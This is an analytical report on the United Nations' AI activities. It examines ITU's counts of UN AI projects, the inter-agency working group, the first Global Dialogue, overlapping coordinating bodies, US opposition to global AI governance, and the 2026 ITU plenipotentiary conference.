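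The next edition, ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), covers 2024 and reports another large rise. In December 2025, ITU counted over 750 initiatives on the hub. A briefing by Scarabino (2026) for ITU's member states gives a slightly higher figure.

| List | Projects | UN bodies | Projects per body |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older edition, probably 2021 | 226 | 40 | 5.7 |
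| 2022 edition (worked back from the 2023 edition) | about 281 | about 40 | about 7 |
| 2023 edition | 406 | 47 | 8.6 |
| 2024 edition | 729 | 53 | 13.8 |
| Hub, December 2025 | over 750 | not given | not given |
| Hub, 2026 | over 785 | 55 | about 14.3 |

The 2023 edition gives a total of 408 projects, but ITU has since used 406 without explaining the change. With either figure, the number of projects rose by about 80% in the 2024 edition, while the number of bodies rose by 13%.

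### New projects or fuller reporting?

Nearly all the extra projects must have come from bodies that were already taking part, because the chapters from the six bodies that joined in 2024 fill about 17 of the report's 500 pages.

The World Bank's chapter grew from 12 pages to 54, which accounts for almost a third of all the pages added. It is now the longest chapter, followed by those of the UN Development Programme with 48 pages, UNESCO with 34, the United Nations University with 28 and UNICEF with 27. Together these five chapters fill nearly two fifths of the report. The Bank may have started many AI projects in a year, but it probably also reported its existing work more fully.

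Page counts are only a rough guide to activity. The World Food Programme's chapter shrank from 16 pages to five in the same edition, but its work on AI is unlikely to have fallen by two thirds. The report grew by 37% in length while the number of projects rose by 80%, so the average project takes up less space. Some bodies may now list as several projects what they would once have described as one.

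The list also keeps completed projects, so it will tend to grow even if agencies start new ones no faster than before. In the 2023 edition, 22% of projects were complete and 65% were ongoing, and many had no end date.

ITU interprets changes in the totals inconsistently. The 2023 edition attributed some year-to-year changes to staff turnover and differences in how much bodies report, but treated the rise in the total as a sign of the UN's growing emphasis on AI. Some of the increase is surely real, since cheap generative AI made chatbots and similar tools much easier to build. But the hub's total in December 2025 was only about 3% above the 2024 edition's, even though AI use was spreading quickly worldwide. It is more plausible that the totals depend heavily on when someone collects the entries and how persistently they ask for them than that the UN's activity suddenly levelled off.

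### Partners and overlaps

The lists are useful for seeing who works on what. An agency planning a crop-forecasting tool can find others that have built one, and a ministry can see which UN bodies are active in its country. The lists also show which subjects are neglected. Clean water, clean energy and ocean life were among the goals with too few projects in both the 2023 and 2024 editions, even though the total number of projects nearly doubled between them.

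The lists also show overlaps. UNESCO and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) were each assessing countries' readiness for AI. UNDP's assessment had reached three countries and was due to reach 35 during 2024. It builds on UNESCO's Recommendation, so the two assessments may complement each other, but a busy government might reasonably ask why it needs both. The white paper also mentions several observatories, including UNESCO's on ethics and governance and another on AI in cities.

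The share of UN AI projects with any partner fell from almost 60% to about 45% in the 2024 edition. UN DESA, the Secretariat's department for economic and social affairs, reports that projects with government partners rose by 37% and those with other international organizations by 56%. But projects overall rose by about 80%, so both made up a smaller share than before. On those figures, only about a quarter of the net increase involved a partner. Some bodies may have left the question about partners blank, but the lists do not show that the UN's AI work is becoming better coordinated.

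### Using AI and governing it

Almost none of this growth is evidence that the UN governs AI. A chatbot that answers questions about public services and a model that predicts food shortages both use AI and may be well worth having, but neither limits what a developer can build or sell. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) nevertheless cites the rise from 406 to 729 as part of the UN's growing role in AI governance. It describes the projects as a mixture of humanitarian applications, climate modelling, education and "governance pilots". ITU's published totals do not separate the pilots from the rest.

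Using AI helps an agency govern it, because staff who have bought and tested a system know more about how it fails. This is a reason to list both rules and projects, but the number of projects doesn't measure how much staff have learned.

The white paper is the better source for signs that UN guidance has changed what people do. Scotland built UNICEF's guidance on AI and children into its national AI strategy. INTERPOL and 15 law enforcement agencies tested a UN toolkit for police use of AI, and some states were considering putting UN limits on facial recognition into their own laws. Microsoft and other companies sit on a council that supports UNESCO's Recommendation, but the white paper gives no example of a developer that changed, delayed or withdrew a model because of a UN instrument.

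The UN has far more control over its own use of AI, because an agency's head does not need a treaty to set rules for the agency's staff or refuse to buy a product that breaks them. The UN Chief Executives Board (2025) treats the UN's own use as a separate subject, under a task force of its management committee. In the survey for the white paper, about nine of the 37 organizations that were using AI or exploring its use had no internal policy or guidelines for it.

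## The working group, the Global Dialogue and ITU's place among UN bodies

In September 2022, the CEB endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI in the UN system, giving UN agencies without their own AI policy a common one to use. The working group wrote the principles after UNESCO's member states adopted their Recommendation, according to the CEB's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*. They cover every stage of an AI system's life. They were the closest thing to a rule that the group produced, and they applied only to the UN itself.

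### Five years under a committee

The HLCP created the group in October 2020 as a temporary body and approved its terms of reference in March 2021. These made it responsible for sharing information within the UN, strengthening the agencies' own skills, adding to existing efforts, and helping agencies cooperate on training for member states, but not for deciding which agency should do what.

By October 2024 the white paper was finished, and states had just adopted the Global Digital Compact, a voluntary agreement on digital cooperation that called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. With new structures on the way, the HLCP extended the group for only 12 months and asked for a few practical products, including an AI "toolbox" and a common online platform (ITU, 2025).

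The platform became the UN AI Resource Hub. In its account of the group's final report, the CEB mentions the Hub but not the toolbox, which the white paper had recommended and which had more to do with governance than the Hub did.

### Closed by one body, continued by two others

The group delivered its final report in October 2025. The HLCP thanked it and ended its mandate, explaining that the committee's subgroups are temporary and deal with the UN's internal affairs. ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* omits that decision and describes the group as having been elevated to a "stable institutional coordination mechanism" with ITU and UNESCO as its secretariat. The two accounts are compatible, and ITU's *Collaboration with the United Nations System* (2026) gives both.

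The biggest change is who supervises the group. The HLCP could set it a deadline, ask it for specific products and close it down. ITU's descriptions of the new arrangement don't mention a committee taking over this role. The group no longer has to justify its existence every year, but it has probably also lost its direct route to the heads of UN organizations, who endorsed both the principles and the white paper through the CEB.

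ITU and UNESCO still co-chair the working group. ITU's 2026 documents name the institutions but no individuals, so it is unclear whether Lamanauskas kept his seat. Since May 2025 he has also chaired the management committee of the UN International Computing Centre, which supplies UN bodies with cloud computing, cybersecurity and AI services at cost. That post may have more effect on what agencies do than the working group has, because agencies that share a system don't each have to buy their own.

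It is hard to tell whether the group's membership changed, because the reported figures are imprecise. ITU put it at almost 50 UN bodies in November 2025 and over 50 that December. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) gives over 60 in March, while the April document gives over 40, apparently for the group's time under the HLCP. If membership did grow by ten in a few months, that would suggest that agencies valued the group.

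### What the General Assembly asked of it

The General Assembly also gave the group a reason to continue. In resolution 79/325, which set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, it asked the Secretary-General to arrange support for them "within existing resources and mandates" and to draw on capacities across the UN, "including those of" the working group.

That gave the group recognition but no budget. The Assembly also addressed its request to the Secretary-General, who has no authority over ITU or UNESCO. Two months later, the HLCP closed the group. If the two agencies had let it lapse then, the Assembly would have been relying on a body that no longer existed.

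ITU reports that it used the group to consult UN bodies about the Dialogue and to coordinate them while the Panel was being formed. An open call for the Panel drew more than 2,600 candidates for 40 places. In December 2025 the Assembly gave the group the more definite task of mapping the UN's programmes for building countries' AI skills. The task was part of a resolution reviewing 20 years of work since the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN conference on digital development.

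### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside ITU's AI for Good summit. ITU, UNESCO, the Secretary-General's office and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which is part of the UN Secretariat, provided its joint secretariat. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the work for the first session only. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN co-chaired the Dialogue.

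Consultations began in January and drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means developing the skills and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

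The governments' answer suits ITU, which offers courses and technical advice. ITU has much less to offer those who put safety first, if by safety they mean testing the most powerful models. Because it is accountable to governments, it will probably expand its training before it takes up such testing.

Leaders from more than 160 countries took part, according to Bogdan-Martin's *Together for AI for Good* (2026). She called the Dialogue and the Panel's first evidence "an important waypoint", which is a fair description. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a yearly meeting whose co-chairs write a summary and pass participants' suggestions to the Panel. Under that design, the Dialogue mainly produces a record of what participants said.

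The Dialogue went well as a test of coordination, since separate organizations put on a meeting for most of the world's governments within a year of the resolution, with no new money guaranteed. But each organization gained visibility from it, and none had to give up a project or a subject. ITU overstated the result when it announced that the Dialogue "corrects that imbalance" between the countries that shape AI rules and those that live with the results, because a seat at a two-day meeting can't do that alone.

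### "Part of ecosystem"

In the "Regulating AI" podcast interview that Mukherjee wrote up, Lamanauskas made modest claims for ITU, calling it "a part of ecosystem" and saying it was not the beginning or end of everything. He thinks innovators should move fast, and that standards then help their inventions spread by letting different systems work together.

ITU contributes standards, training and a meeting place, alongside UNESCO's work on ethics and the sector agencies' expertise. It counted about 200 AI standards, published or in preparation, in 2024 and over 470 by late 2025. The growth is hard to interpret because the March 2026 report uses the later figure for standards "and related publications".

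Many of these standards have little to do with AI risk. ITU's multimedia study group has published more than 150 of them, on subjects including video surveillance and intelligent vehicles, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025). Other standards help operators run telephone networks. The multimedia group is also working on ways to evaluate AI models, and another study group has written a standard for assessing AI's environmental impact.

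ITU's best case for a larger role may be its work on AI agents, systems that act online for their users. Bogdan-Martin pointed out in July that agents buy and sell things but have no phone numbers, passports or ID numbers. ITU is bringing experts together to write standards for verifying agents' identities. It has relevant experience, since its members developed the international system of telephone numbers and a widely used standard for digital certificates. A reliable identity would help a bank trace an agent that empties an account, but the bank still wouldn't know beforehand whether the agent was safe.

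ITU's training is closer to the help Lamanauskas says the agency gives governments, which do most of the enforcing. A course launched in October 2025 covers AI ethics, cybersecurity and law, and participants draft five-year plans for governing AI. The first session drew people from about 30 countries. A few trained officials may be more useful to a government with no AI rules than another set of principles.

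On 10 July 2025, Lamanauskas moderated a discussion among 14 leaders from the UN and other international organizations, each of whom had three minutes to speak. Introducing them, he praised the UN Group on the Information Society, an older coordinating body, saying "we don't just meet once a year, we actually deliver". According to Digital Watch's *United Nations High-Level Leaders' Dialogue* (2025), the World Meteorological Organization spoke about flood warnings, the International Labour Organization about retraining, and the UN refugee agency about getting displaced people online.

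In the most useful exchange, Sameer Chauhan of the International Computing Centre said that fragmented technology was holding UN agencies back, and he wanted them to build shared AI tools. Maximo Torero of the Food and Agriculture Organization disagreed, saying that the UN's advantage lay on "the demand side", in knowing what people need, rather than in developing AI. Lamanauskas, the moderator, was not quite neutral, since he had begun chairing the computing centre's management committee two months earlier.

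Dividing the work by field can accommodate both men's views, with the centre running common systems and FAO explaining what farmers need. But somebody still has to decide how much money each gets, and the UN has no single budget for that.

### Too many coordinators

By 2026 the UN had several bodies coordinating its work on AI or on digital policy more broadly:

| Body | Who leads or runs it | Main task |
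|---|---|---|
| Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | ITU and UNESCO | Coordinating the UN's work on AI |
| Working Group on Digital Technologies | ITU and ODET | Carrying out the Global Digital Compact |
| Its subgroup on AI | ITU, ODET and UNESCO | The Compact's provisions on AI |
| UN Group on the Information Society | Rotating chair, ITU as secretariat | Coordinating digital policy in general |
| Secretariat of the Global Dialogue, first session | ITU and UNESCO, with ODET and the Secretary-General's office | Organizing the meeting |
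| Secretariat of the Scientific Panel | ODET, with ITU, UNESCO and the Secretary-General's office | Supporting the experts |

The working group and the AI subgroup can look like duplicates because they share two of their leaders and much of their subject. ITU responds that the two now meet jointly at regular intervals, which should at least prevent them from giving the Dialogue and the Panel different advice. ITU also appears in every row of the table, so its staff can pass information from one body to another. But if the joint meetings work well, there is little reason to keep both groups.

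ODET's job sounds much like the working group's. ITU's announcement describes ODET as the "UN system-wide focal point" for digital cooperation, responsible for coordinating efforts on AI governance and advising senior UN leaders. The main difference between ODET and ITU is that ODET answers to the Secretary-General and ITU does not, so a new Secretary-General can redirect ODET in January but will still have to persuade ITU. ODET can also speak for the Secretary-General, but it lacks ITU's standards-making membership of engineers and companies.

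ITU has gone further in sorting out its own AI work than the white paper did for the UN as a whole. In 2025 Bogdan-Martin began a review that counted over 100 AI activities within the agency, to decide whether to expand, keep or end each one. ITU could do this because one person had the authority to order the review.

### Washington says no

White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the Trump administration "totally reject[s] global governance of AI", Common Dreams reports. He had told the UN Security Council much the same in September 2025. In his view, bureaucracies and centralized control would hold back the adoption of AI.

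The United States also voted against the list of members for the Scientific Panel, although the list includes two Americans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. Two years earlier, in 2024, the United States had proposed the General Assembly's resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China, and passed without a vote, BTW Media reports.

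Nothing in the UN's current work amounts to centralized control. The Dialogue produces summaries, the Panel produces assessments, and ITU's standards are voluntary. Lamanauskas's approach should be about the least objectionable kind of global governance for a government that dislikes treaties. Kratsios could answer that voluntary standards become binding once other countries write them into law, and American companies would then have to follow them in those markets. That would be a burden, although companies can help write ITU standards and would have no such role in drafting a foreign law.

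Staying away from ITU also means losing influence over its work. Stokel-Walker reports that Arnaud Taddei of Broadcom, who chairs ITU's study group on security, complained in July that Western executives no longer know what ITU is, while the Chinese "have organized themselves". Taddei has an interest in promoting ITU, but his group is the one working on the identity and security of AI agents, and American companies would want a say in those rules.

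Other states share the United States' unease. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Fewer than half of the states taking part supported it. The objections varied, though. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. The EU thought it prejudged a separate UN process. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

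Zambia said it abstained because there was no secured money to help poorer countries take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue. This is more worrying for Lamanauskas than the EU's and Canada's objections, because his case rests on including those countries. A better draft may win over the EU and Canada, but the right to take part is of little use to a government that can't afford to attend.

### How far ITU's remit should stretch

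Europe's concern about ITU is narrower than Washington's. In *EU-holdninger, der skal indtages med henblik på ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026), the Council of the EU supports ITU's work on AI with other UN agencies and mentions the AI for Good summits approvingly. It also wants ITU to keep to its mandate, avoid overlapping with other organizations, and not raise the nominal value of the unit that determines states' dues. Without an increase, the extra funding for AI that ITU had requested that spring would have to come from donors or from its other work.

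The Internet Society, a non-profit organization that defends the existing way of running the internet, opposed proposals to extend ITU's remit into internet architecture and identifiers. These old disputes were about the internet, but they could merge with disputes about AI. If ITU's members write standards for identifying AI agents, and agents do most of their work online, somebody will probably object that ITU is regulating the internet indirectly.

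The United States made the most far-reaching proposal for the Doha conference, which was to change Resolution 214, ITU's main mandate for work on AI. Member states had adopted the resolution in 2022, partly on the initiative of the United States and Canada. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, the consultant Anthony Rutkowski reports that the United States now wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" in the text with "super intelligence" and prohibit ITU from supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. He describes the five other proposals, including a joint one from China, India and Vietnam, as modest.

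The American text would have conflicted with the core of Lamanauskas's case. ITU could have kept writing technical standards, but it would have been hard to justify helping a ministry draft AI rules, which he regards as part of ITU's job.

The conference ended on 27 November. It was attended by 179 member states, and 158 signed its Final Acts. Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that the states reached consensus on priorities that include AI. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* lists AI standards for security and interoperability, along with help for developing countries in building technical expertise. The United States could accept all of these, and they fit ITU's traditional work. ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorized users, so the public does not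 yet know whether the states accepted any of the American changes to Resolution 214.
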